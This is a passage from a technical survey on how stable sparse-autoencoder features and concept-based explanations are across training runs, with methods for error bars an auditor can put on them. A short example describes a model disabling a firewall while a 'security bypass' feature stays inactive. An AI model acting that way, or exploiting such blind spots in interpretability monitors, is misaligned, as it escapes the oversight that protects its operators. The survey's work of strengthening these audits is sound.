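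Refitting on resampled training text transfers less well from PMF, and the compute it takes is only one reason. PMF users need the bootstrap because they cannot collect more samples of last year's air. Training text is usually plentiful, so an auditor can draw a fresh set of documents for each run. Fresh documents also make a better test, because a bootstrap resample contains only about 63 percent of the original documents, some of them several times. Match rates increase with the amount of text, so that loss of variety could make features look less stable than they are.

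The percentile intervals of PMF are harder to copy. They take 50 to 100 refits, and with ten runs the 5th percentile is essentially the smallest value. An auditor could report how far a feature's direction moved between runs, but only runs with a match would contribute. A match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, so the range could never show a shift of more than 46 degrees. The auditor would have to report the reappearance rate first, because it includes the runs in which the feature disappeared.

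For most audits, the practical approach is to choose the important features in one SAE, train perhaps ten more with new seeds and new text in a new order, and report how many of them contain each feature. If all ten contain a feature, that would support a reappearance rate of at least 0.69 for that training recipe, but it would not rule out other dictionaries that fit equally well.

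## Finding other dictionaries that fit equally well

A feature that recurs in all ten training runs may still be one of several that fit the activations equally well. An auditor has to search for the others deliberately. The algebra that lets two PMF factors mix also applies to SAE features, although sparsity limits the mixing far more.

### Rotating two features

Suppose two features have directions $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ and activities $z_1$ and $z_2$ on some token. For any number $t$,

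$$z_1\mathbf{w}_1 + z_2\mathbf{w}_2 = z_1(\mathbf{w}_1 - t\,\mathbf{w}_2) + (z_2 + t\,z_1)\,\mathbf{w}_2$$

The right-hand side gives feature 1 a new direction and feature 2 a new activity, and the reconstruction is the same on every token. (An SAE that keeps its directions at length one would rescale the new direction and adjust feature 1's activity to match.)

Sparsity usually rules this out. Suppose each feature is active on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the other. With a positive $t$, feature 2 also becomes active wherever feature 1 is, which nearly doubles how often feature 2 is active. A sparsity penalty discourages that, and a TopK SAE would have to drop some other feature from those tokens. With a negative $t$, feature 2's activity would fall below zero on nearly all of feature 1's tokens, which ordinary SAEs don't allow.

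Neither obstacle remains if feature 2 is already active on every token where feature 1 is active. This happens when two features always occur together, or when a specific feature such as "labrador" occurs only alongside a general one such as "dog". A positive $t$ then adds no active features, and a negative $t$ can go as low as minus the smallest value of $z_2/z_1$ on those tokens. If the two directions are perpendicular and both activities equal 1 on every "labrador" token, the "labrador" direction can turn up to 45 degrees towards "dog" or almost 90 degrees away from it. Every direction in that range reconstructs the activations exactly, with no extra active features.

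Overlap is usually partial. If feature 2 is active on 95 percent of feature 1's tokens, a positive $t$ adds one active feature on each of the remaining 5 percent. An auditor can compute this share for every pair of features from the codes, without retraining.

The rotation changes neither the plane that contains both directions nor the combined contribution $z_1\mathbf{w}_1 + z_2\mathbf{w}_2$. An auditor who can't separate two features can still report their plane and combined contribution.

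### Absorption

At the end of the "labrador" range, where $t = -1$, the "dog" feature switches off on labrador tokens and the "labrador" feature carries both meanings. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They built artificial activations from four perpendicular features, including a general feature active on 25 percent of inputs and a specific feature active on 5 percent, always alongside the general one. The SAE learned a general feature that was inactive whenever the specific one was present, and a specific feature whose direction was the sum of the two original directions. When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

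The L1 penalty on total activity in their SAE explains the result. On the shared inputs, the correct features have a total activity of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them has a total of only $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The total falls steadily as $t$ goes from 0 to −1, so training has a slope to follow. A TopK SAE has no such slope and gains only at the end, when the general feature switches off and frees a slot for another feature.

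The same thing happens in SAEs trained on language models. In one for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it supplied a similar amount of that direction. When they removed this component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. A "security bypass" feature could stay inactive while a model disables a firewall, because a "firewall" feature represents the concept on those tokens.

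Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, generalizes the argument. With an L1 penalty, the best dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. For features $i$ and $j$ that are both inactive on some tokens, his condition reduces to

$$\max_{z_j = 0} z_i \;\geq\; \left(1 - \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\right)\bar{z}_i$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is feature $i$'s average activity over all tokens. If "labrador" is never active without "dog", the left-hand side is zero, so the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. Training therefore has to turn the pair into features that don't overlap, by absorption or by splitting "dog" into breeds.

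The L1 penalty thus removes the ambiguity, but the resulting features aren't necessarily the true ones. Suppose two perpendicular features always occur together, and the ratio of their activities varies between 1/2 and 2. The data then fill a wedge narrower than the right angle between the true directions. Features along the edges of the wedge reconstruct everything with less total activity, so they have a lower penalty, although both are mixtures of the true features. Training might produce the same two mixtures with every seed.

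Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of a GPT-2 SAE with an L1 penalty and found no pair that broke his condition on the training text. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but he did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, usually because one feature was active only when another was. An auditor whose transcripts are full of code may therefore find such nested features in an SAE that had none on its training text.

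How strongly training penalizes active features also matters. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a different collapse, which they also call absorption: one shared direction, such as "fruit", replaces several specific features. Suppose $k$ specific features are active at once, each differing from the shared direction by a residual of size $\alpha$, and every active feature costs $\lambda$. Separate features cost $k\lambda$, while one shared feature costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared feature is cheaper when

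$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

In simulations, the switch came within 15 percent of this value in all 30 settings they tried.

### When only one decomposition is possible

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, review when factorizations are identifiable, meaning that any alternative that fits equally well only reorders or rescales the parts. A sparse dictionary is identifiable only if its directions are distinct enough and its concepts occur in varied enough combinations.

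One measure of distinctness is the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent. If two different codes with $k$ active features each give the same reconstruction, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero. A spark above $2k$ rules this out, so each reconstruction has only one code with $k$ active features. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, but a single pair of opposite directions lowers it to 2, and SAEs often learn such pairs.

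Cosine similarities are easier to check. A standard guarantee of unique codes requires every pair of directions to have an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$, which is 0.008 for $k = 64$ active features. But any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035, so no GPT-2 dictionary of that size can meet this requirement. Its codes might still be unique.

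Restricted isometry is a less strict condition. It requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert^2 \leq \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} \rVert^2 \leq (1+\delta)\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert^2$$

for every code with at most a given number of active features. If $\delta$ is small, any small group of directions is nearly perpendicular, so its members can't stand in for one another. Checking this for every possible group is also infeasible.

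Even a good set of directions is hard to recover if the concepts never appear separately in the data. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello require that, for each feature, there are two tokens that share that feature and no other. They also require that no two features always occur together, because the directions of such features could be rotated without worsening the fit. More text helps only if it contains new combinations of features. Not knowing the number of features in advance is less of an obstacle in theory, since *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives an identifiability theorem that covers this case.

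### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Two runs that learn exactly the same dictionary can still assign different codes to the same token. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with four directions in one plane, one horizontal, one vertical, and two tilted between them. If the tilted directions are proportional to (2, 1) and (1, 2), the point (3, 3) is either three units of horizontal plus three of vertical, or one copy each of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both codes reconstruct the point exactly with two active features, but they use different features. Their theorem states that, with such a dictionary, for any continuous encoder there is another that reconstructs the data just as accurately but activates different features on some inputs. Experiments are needed to measure how much this affects real SAEs.

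They also prove that two SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and codes if their reconstruction error is low enough everywhere, the data are varied enough, and the directions satisfy an approximate isometry condition. The isometry condition can be estimated because it applies only to the features active on any two observed tokens. While formalizing the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that their original assumption about varied data was too weak and strengthened it. The error that the theorem allows shrinks as the number of possible sets of active features grows. With 40 active features out of 4,096, there are about $10^{96}$ such sets, so the allowed error is far below what any real SAE achieves.

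To estimate the isometry condition for a set $S$ of features, they use

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \neq j \in S} \cos^2(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)$$

which is zero if all the directions are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.10. An ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.183, so the features it used together overlapped more than random ones would.

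Nelson and colleagues tried three changes. They first allowed negative activities, so that one feature can replace two opposite ones. They then added a penalty on $R$, and finally replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over several steps. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M. "Code overlap" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after one-to-one matching. The "slow solver" builds each code without the encoder, adding one feature at a time.

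| SAE | Average similarity of directions | Code overlap | Code overlap, slow solver | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.166 |
| With signed activities | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.179 |
| With multi-step encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.148 |

For the ordinary SAE, an overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of the 40 features active on a token. Signed activities raise this to about 31. The isometry penalty helps the slow solver, as the theory predicts, but lowers agreement between the SAEs' own encoders. The full version has the lowest reconstruction error and the least agreement. On artificial data with independent random directions, the same version reached an overlap of 0.997. Nelson and colleagues suspect the difference is largely due to optimization.

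A high reappearance rate therefore supports the claim that a feature exists, but gives much less support to the claim that it was active at a particular point in a transcript. The auditor can test the second claim by encoding the same transcript with several SAEs and counting how many activate the matching feature at that point.

### Regions that recur when features don't

Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 GPT-2 SAEs to ask what the unstable features have in common. They measured how many dimensions a group of directions occupies with the effective rank, computed from the group's singular values $\sigma_k$:

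$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a group of features equals the number of dimensions if the group spreads evenly over them, and is lower if a few dimensions dominate. For equally large groups, the effective rank of the unstable features was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for the stable ones. The main dimensions of the unstable group in one run also accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one run worked about equally well on another.

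They then tested whether ambiguity within a small region could cause this. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The part of the dictionary that represented the plane was still more similar across runs than chance would predict.

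Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the low match rate. With four evenly spaced directions in a plane, every other direction in it is within 45 degrees of one of them, which would count as a match. The low rate suggests that many learned features lay partly outside the plane or were bunched together inside it. The GPT-2 evidence is also less specific than it sounds, because 0.59 to 0.65 of 768 dimensions is still about 450 to 500 dimensions.

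Curved concepts can also produce equally valid dictionaries. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that Llama 3.1 8B represents some concepts along curves and surfaces, with the days of the week forming a loop. An SAE could represent the loop with a few features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch, and there are many ways to choose either set. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) contains a related proof that adding a rotated direction within a concept's subspace can lower the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, even when the existing directions span the subspace.

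Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, which mostly mixed the two approaches. For calendar years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Reconstructing a concept well took many more features than the concept had dimensions, so no single feature represented it.

They also tested ways to find features that belong together. Comparing the features' directions worked poorly, because features for different stretches of a curve can point in very different directions. Correlations in activity, including negative ones, worked better, because features that divide up a concept are rarely active at the same time. They estimated these links with a model from physics that separates direct links from indirect ones. It recovered the known groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still consider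 such grouping unreliable, because many features respond to several things.

### Many ways to build one dominant direction

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in the middle layers of ten language models, a few extremely large values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the activations along a single direction, $\mathbf{v}$. An SAE can rebuild one unit of $\mathbf{v}$ with a single feature that points along it, or with two features, $(\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{u})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u})/\sqrt{2}$, whose parts along $\mathbf{u}$ cancel. This works for any $\mathbf{u}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so there are infinitely many solutions, and the training objective of a TopK SAE doesn't favor any of them as long as the SAE has spare slots.

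Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing them harmed the model's next-token predictions. In five of the models, only 5 to 11 percent of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 47 to 63 percent of the whole dictionary. In four models where they tested the cause, removing only the parts perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ caused 88 to 100 percent of the harm. These features therefore seemed important largely because removing one broke the cancellation.

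Gerasimov and colleagues had found that stable features matter more, but the two results are compatible. Features that build $\mathbf{v}$ jointly are only about 1 percent of a dictionary, and across all features importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation. The problem is worst at the top of the ranking, where an auditor is most likely to look. It doesn't affect every model. In two Gemma-2 models, where $\mathbf{v}$ is less dominant, about 90 percent of the top 50 features recurred.

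A small L1 penalty nearly eliminated the problem in GPT-2, raising the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 percent while changing the reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1 percent. Producing one unit of $\mathbf{v}$ takes a total activity of 1 with a single feature and about 1.41 with two, so the penalty is lower for the single feature or combinations close to it. Removing $\mathbf{v}$ from the activations before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44 to 68 percent of features recurred after this change, so other sources of ambiguity remained.

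### SAEs designed for stability

Some researchers change the SAE so that separate training runs agree more often. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, it raised the stable share from 52 to 72 percent and lowered the variance explained from 89.2 to 87.6 percent. Giving more weight to directions in which activations vary little also reduced instability, but made reconstruction substantially worse.

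Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, require each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, much as GeomNMF uses nearly pure air samples. This constraint made dictionaries more consistent for images, but when Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

Ordered SAEs try to put features in a fixed sequence. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train the dictionary so that its first feature, its first two, its first three and so on each reconstruct the activations as well as possible. They prove that this recovers the true features in order of frequency, but the proof assumes a spark above $2k$ and data that already determine the dictionary up to order and scale. The method therefore only has to settle the order, which matching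 does anyway. On Gemma-2 2B, ordered SAEs were less stable on average than Matryoshka SAEs, which order features in a few large groups. Only the first 1,024 to 2,048 or so features were more stable.

These designs make runs agree by favouring one solution over others. That helps two auditors compare results, but it doesn't show that the data rule out the other solutions.

### A displacement analysis for an SAE

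PMF users look for those other solutions by pushing one fitted value away from its optimum and refitting the rest. Nobody appears to have published the same analysis for an SAE. Delisle and Tan came close when they initialized one feature of a GPT-2 SAE along $\mathbf{v}$ and trained the whole SAE without holding that feature fixed. The median number of features combining to build $\mathbf{v}$ fell from 65 to one, and the median share of the remaining variance left unexplained rose from 0.149 to 0.165.

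Pushing each of the 12.6 million decoder values in a GPT-2 dictionary separately is infeasible. With ten refits per value and only 2 million tokens per refit, the analysis would use as much text as 250,000 ordinary training runs of a billion tokens. It would also reveal little, because changing one entry out of 768 hardly changes a feature's direction, while rotation changes many entries together.

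An auditor can instead turn the whole direction of a chosen feature. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a perpendicular direction of length one, the displaced feature is

$$\mathbf{w}(\theta) = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{w} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

and the analysis could run as follows:

1. Choose a feature that the audit relies on and a few rival directions to turn it towards. Good candidates are features that are nearly always active alongside it and the closest features in other training runs. Absorbed features no longer occur together, so the auditor should also train a simple classifier for the concept and use its direction.
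2. Turn the feature by a small angle and hold its direction fixed.
3. Starting from the trained SAE, refit the encoder and all the other directions at the same sparsity.
4. Refit once more with the feature fixed at its original direction, for the same number of steps, and subtract that loss. Otherwise the benefit of extra training would hide part of the damage.
5. Increase the angle until the loss on new text exceeds a set limit, then repeat in the opposite direction.
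6. Check whether the displaced feature has taken over another feature's tokens, which would be a factor swap.

Refitting only the codes would be faster, but other features couldn't turn to compensate, so the range would come out too narrow. With four rival directions, two signs and five angles, one feature needs 40 refits. At 2 million tokens each, that is 80 million tokens, or 8 percent of a billion-token training run. Refits this short may not find the best alternative. In the GPT-2 experiments, starting a feature along $\mathbf{v}$ raised the error by about 11 percent, and 68 percent of the top 50 features then recurred. With the L1 penalty, 94.9 percent recurred and the error did not rise. A rise in loss can thus come from poor optimization, so the auditor should repeat, with more training, the refits that set the limits of the range.

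The hardest choice is how much extra loss to allow. PMF's smallest limit, a rise of 4 in $Q$, depends on known measurement uncertainties, which activations don't have. An auditor could use the typical size of the SAE's residuals instead, but a million GPT-2 tokens contain 768 million values, so a rise of 4 would be about one part in 200 million. Only rotations that leave the loss almost unchanged would pass. The limit would also become stricter with every token added, even though the residuals come from the SAE's own failures and don't average out like independent noise.

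Several substitutes are possible, but none has the statistical meaning of the original. The most natural is the spread in loss between training runs with different seeds. If an auditor would have accepted any of those runs, a displaced dictionary with a loss in the same range should be acceptable too. Alternatively, the auditor can replace the language model's activations with their reconstruction and allow only a small rise in next-token prediction error. This limit has a practical meaning, but it can miss features that matter only in rare situations.

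Whatever the limit on the average loss, the auditor should also measure the loss on a fixed set of tokens where the feature or its rivals are active. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and deleting it would double the error there. The average error over all tokens would rise by only about 0.1 percent, so a limit of 0.1 percent of the average would allow a dictionary that lacks the feature entirely.

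Limits on explained variance are also unsafe when one direction dominates. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the variance outside $\mathbf{v}$ unexplained. If total explained variance were allowed to fall by 0.1 percentage points, the error could more than triple.

Any single limit is debatable, so an auditor should report the range of angles at several limits and compare them, which doesn't require knowing the correct limit. As in PMF, a range that doubles when the limit quadruples suggests that the feature is well determined. A wide range that barely changes suggests that the feature can rotate freely until non-negativity or sparsity stops it.

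### When to report a subspace

If a feature can turn a long way without much loss, or keeps recurring only as a different mixture of the same neighbours, the auditor should report the group's subspace instead of the single feature. The group should be small, and it should recur. To check this, the auditor finds the corresponding group in another SAE from its activity on the same transcripts, and measures how much of the original direction lies in the subspace that the second group spans:

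$$c = \lVert P\,\mathbf{w} \rVert^2$$

where $P$ projects onto that subspace. A random subspace of $m$ dimensions would give $c = m/d$ on average. For five features in GPT-2 that is less than 1 percent, so a value of 90 percent in run after run would be strong evidence that the model uses the region. For a region of 450 dimensions it is already 59 percent, and the region is too large to support any specific label.

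The auditor can then report the group's combined contribution at each point in the transcript, which stays the same when its features rotate among themselves. If a "security bypass" feature keeps mixing with features for passwords and administrator rights, the evidence may support a claim that the model represented something about access control, but not specifically a bypass. If no small region recurs either, the auditor should report that the decomposition doesn't determine the feature, even if its label is convincing.

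## Error bars for concept-based explanations

Concept-based explanations describe a model with a few dozen concepts, or only one, whereas an SAE gives an auditor thousands of features. Some methods extract the concepts by factoring activations, much as PMF extracts sources from air samples, and the PMF error analyses suit them well. Others start from a concept, such as stripes, that the analyst names and illustrates with examples. These methods don't factor activations, so their uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of examples.

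### Extracting concepts by factorization

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, developed a method called ICE for image classifiers. Near its output, a network such as ResNet-50 describes an image as a 7-by-7 grid of positions with 2,048 values at each. None of these values is negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero. ICE collects the vectors for every position in many images of one class into a table $V$ and splits it:

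$$V = SP + U, \qquad S \geq 0,\; P \geq 0$$

Each row of $P$ is the direction of one concept, $S$ holds the amount of each concept at each position, and $U$ is the residual. This is the PMF model without the measurement uncertainties. Zhang and colleagues extracted 5 to 50 concepts per class.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same factorization to random crops of images that the model assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly. It solves for the amounts with the concepts fixed, then for the concepts with the amounts fixed, and repeats. Each step is easy, but the procedure may stop at a local minimum, and Fel and colleagues add that the solution is generally not unique. For a new image, *CRAFT* keeps the concepts fixed and solves for the amounts directly, which avoids the errors an SAE's encoder can make.

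To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers $M$ between 0 and 1 and records the model's output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in $Y$ that remains, on average, when all the other multipliers stay fixed:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

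In one example, ResNet-50 labelled an image of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, and people often wear ski pants to shovel snow. An auditor who wants to repeat this explanation needs to know whether another fit of the decomposition would also contain a ski-pants concept.

### Bootstrap and displacement with tens of concepts

The bootstrap needs almost no changes. The auditor has to resample whole images, because the 49 positions in one image share much of their content, as do overlapping crops. The auditor should also recompute each concept's importance in every resample, since that importance depends on the other concepts in the fit.

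Resampling requires modest compute. Zhang and colleagues needed about 1,000 hours to evaluate three methods at ten settings on 1,200 classes, or roughly 100 seconds per fit. At that rate, fitting 100 resamples of one class would take about three hours.

Repeating the fit on the same images can give false reassurance. According to Fel and colleagues, a popular software package starts the factorization from a randomized singular value decomposition. This gives nearly the same starting point each time, so the fits may agree even when other factorizations are just as good. The auditor should use truly random starts.

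Displacing single values is less practical, because twenty concepts have 40,960 profile values and ten refits per value would take more than a year. An auditor can instead turn one whole concept towards each of the other 19, as with SAE features. Five steps in each direction would require 190 refits, which would take about five hours.

A quick calculation can come before any refitting. In the PMF notation, subtracting $t$ copies of concept 2 from concept 1 leaves the fit unchanged and every value non-negative as long as

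$$-\min_i \frac{g_{i2}}{g_{i1}} \;\leq\; t \;\leq\; \min_j \frac{f_{1j}}{f_{2j}}$$

where the minima skip any zero denominators. A wide range is proof of ambiguity. A narrow one is weak evidence against it, because the calculation holds all the other concepts fixed. With 2,048 channels, some channel will often be zero in concept 1 but not in concept 2, which puts the upper limit at zero. If the value in concept 2 is tiny, however, going past the limit would hardly worsen the fit. Only refitting can detect that kind of ambiguity.

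As with SAEs, the main problem is that the individual values have no measurement uncertainties, so PMF's displacement limits don't carry over. Channels with large values also dominate the fit. Rescaling the channels would change which ones dominate, but the auditor would have to choose the scale.

ICE offers a substitute for those limits. Zhang and colleagues replace the activations with reconstructed ones and measure how often the model still predicts the same class and how much the class score changes. An auditor could accept any displaced solution that keeps both measures within a stated margin.

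An auditor can't use these measures to choose the number of concepts, because they improve as the number grows. Zhang and colleagues also point out that non-negative factorization finds a new set of directions whenever the number changes. A bootstrap at 20 concepts would therefore miss this source of variation, which might matter more than the choice of images. The auditor should repeat the bootstrap at, say, 15 and 25 concepts and check whether the important ones still appear.

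### Signed activations in language models

Activations in language models are often negative, which rules out ordinary non-negative factorization. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) wanted concepts that explain when a classifier is unsure of its predictions. They avoided negative activations by adding a step to the language model BERT, before fine-tuning, that sets negative values in its last embedding layer to zero. Adding this step to a finished model would change the model that the auditor is trying to examine.

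Semi-non-negative factorization leaves the model alone. It lets features have values of either sign and requires only their amounts to be non-negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, apply it to neuron activations in language models. They write the activations as $A \approx ZY$, where the columns of $Z$ are the features and $Y$ holds the amounts. With the amounts fixed, the best features have a direct formula:

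$$Z \leftarrow AY^\top (YY^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The program then updates $Y$ by multiplying each amount by a non-negative number, so no amount can become negative. It also keeps only the largest 1 percent of entries in each feature and sets the rest to zero. The resulting features steered text towards their concepts better than those of public SAEs did.

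Rotation is easier when features can take negative values. In the earlier example of two pollution sources, $t$ had an upper limit only because the amount of lead could not be negative. Without that constraint, every larger value of $t$ also fits the data perfectly.

Sparsity restores some of the lost constraint. A mixture of two features usually involves more neurons than either one, so it would exceed the 1 percent limit unless the two features share neurons. Related features do share neurons. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven weekdays have a common core of neurons, and each day adds a few of its own. An auditor should therefore test closely related features for rotation first. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) instead makes the amounts sparse by penalizing their total, which discourages mixing for the same reason as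 in an SAE.

There is little evidence yet on whether these features recur. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of starting the fit and found similar average scores. At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the concept detection scores were 2.26, 2.45 and 2.35. But two fits can have the same average score without sharing any features.

Shafran and colleagues fitted as many as 400 features to a training set of only 200 sentences, so some features may depend on one or two sentences. Resampling the sentences with a bootstrap would expose such features and take little compute.

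### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues introduced the main method for named concepts, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter when a model recognizes zebras, an analyst would:

1. Collect $n$ images of stripes and $N$ random images.
2. Run them all through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector (CAV) $\mathbf{v}$.
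4. For each zebra image $\mathbf{x}$, calculate how quickly the zebra score would change if the activation moved along the CAV:

$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \nabla g(\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x})) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation and $g$ is the part of the model that turns it into a zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which this sensitivity is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means moving the activation towards stripes almost always raises the zebra score, and 0.5 means no consistent effect.

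A different set of random images gives a different CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore recommended repeating the procedure with several random sets, averaging the scores, and running a t-test against chance. They left open how many sets to use and how large each should be.

### How the random examples move the vector

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the first theoretical answer. They keep the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples grow. This matches practice, because labelled examples are scarce (a typical concept in one standard collection has about 50) while random images are plentiful. For a CAV from penalized logistic regression, $\boldsymbol{\beta}_N$, they prove that

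$$\sqrt{N}\,(\boldsymbol{\beta}_N - \boldsymbol{\beta}_\infty) \xrightarrow{D} \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

For large $N$, the CAV is approximately normally distributed around a limit $\boldsymbol{\beta}_\infty$. Under a further technical condition, its variance falls as $1/N$, so using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to a tenth. The theorem requires the random examples to surround the average concept example in every direction and to have few extreme values. It also assumes that the CAV converges, so it establishes only the speed of convergence and the shape of the distribution.

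The result is simplest for a CAV that is the average concept activation minus the average random activation. If the concept examples are fixed, its total variance is exactly $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)/N$, where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of the random activations.

To test the theory, Wenkmann and Garreau trained CAVs on models for images, text, tables, and images with text. In each experiment they trained 50 CAVs for every value of $N$ between 10 and 300. They conclude that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$ everywhere, but some of their fitted curves fall much more slowly. These are the fits for one layer of ResNet-50:

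| Method | Fitted variance | At $N=10$ | At $N=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $7.24/N + 0.0106$ | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.0999$ | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Hinge loss | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If the variance decayed exactly as $1/N$, it would fall thirtyfold. The difference of means comes fairly close to this, but with hinge loss, the default in the original TCAV software, the variance falls by only about a third. An auditor who keeps the default settings and only adds random images may gain very little precision.

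### Why the score can stay noisy

The sensitivity of a single input inherits the $1/N$ decay because it is a linear function of the CAV. The TCAV score may not, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If an input's sensitivity in the limit is exactly zero, each new CAV puts it slightly above or below zero. More random examples make these deviations smaller, but the sign remains equally likely to be positive or negative.

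Suppose 20 percent of the zebra images are borderline in this way and their signs all flip together. The score then jumps between two values 0.2 apart and has a standard deviation of 0.1, however large $N$ is. If the images flipped independently, most of the changes would cancel out.

Sensitivities of exactly zero are probably rare. An input with a small but non-zero sensitivity eventually settles, though perhaps not within 300 random examples. The plateaus that Wenkmann and Garreau observed may therefore be partly temporary.

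The noise can be large enough to change a conclusion. For one layer of a BERT model that classifies film reviews, the fitted variance of the score levels off at 0.0226, a standard deviation of 0.15, so a single score of 0.65 would be hard to distinguish from no effect. With the difference of means, the variance shows almost no plateau at the same layer, so the choice of classifier matters here too.

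### Dividing 2,000 random examples between runs

For an auditor who needs a stable direction, for example to steer a model, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging many runs with a modest number of examples in each.

Their fit for ResNet-50 with logistic regression shows why. The variance of one run's score is $0.0396/N + 0.00134$. If the auditor divides $R$ random examples equally between $s$ independent runs, each run has $N = R/s$, and the variance of the average is

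$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{0.0396\,s}{R} + 0.00134\right) = \frac{0.0396}{R} + \frac{0.00134}{s}$$

The first term depends only on the total number of examples, so dividing them costs nothing there, while the second term shrinks with every extra run. With 2,000 examples:

| Runs | Examples per run | Variance of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.00136 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.00015 | 0.012 |
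| 40 | 50 | 0.00005 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |

Forty runs give a standard deviation about a fifth of that from a single large run. (The figure for the single run extends the fit well beyond 300 examples, so it is only a guide.)

Going from 40 to 200 runs gains little and may introduce a bias that the formula leaves out. A classifier trained on ten random images finds a cruder direction, and its average score may differ from the one larger samples would give. Averaging over more runs can't remove this bias. To check for it, the auditor should double the number of examples per run and see whether the average changes. The best way to divide examples among runs also depends on the model, layer and software, so Wenkmann and Garreau advise recalculating it each time.

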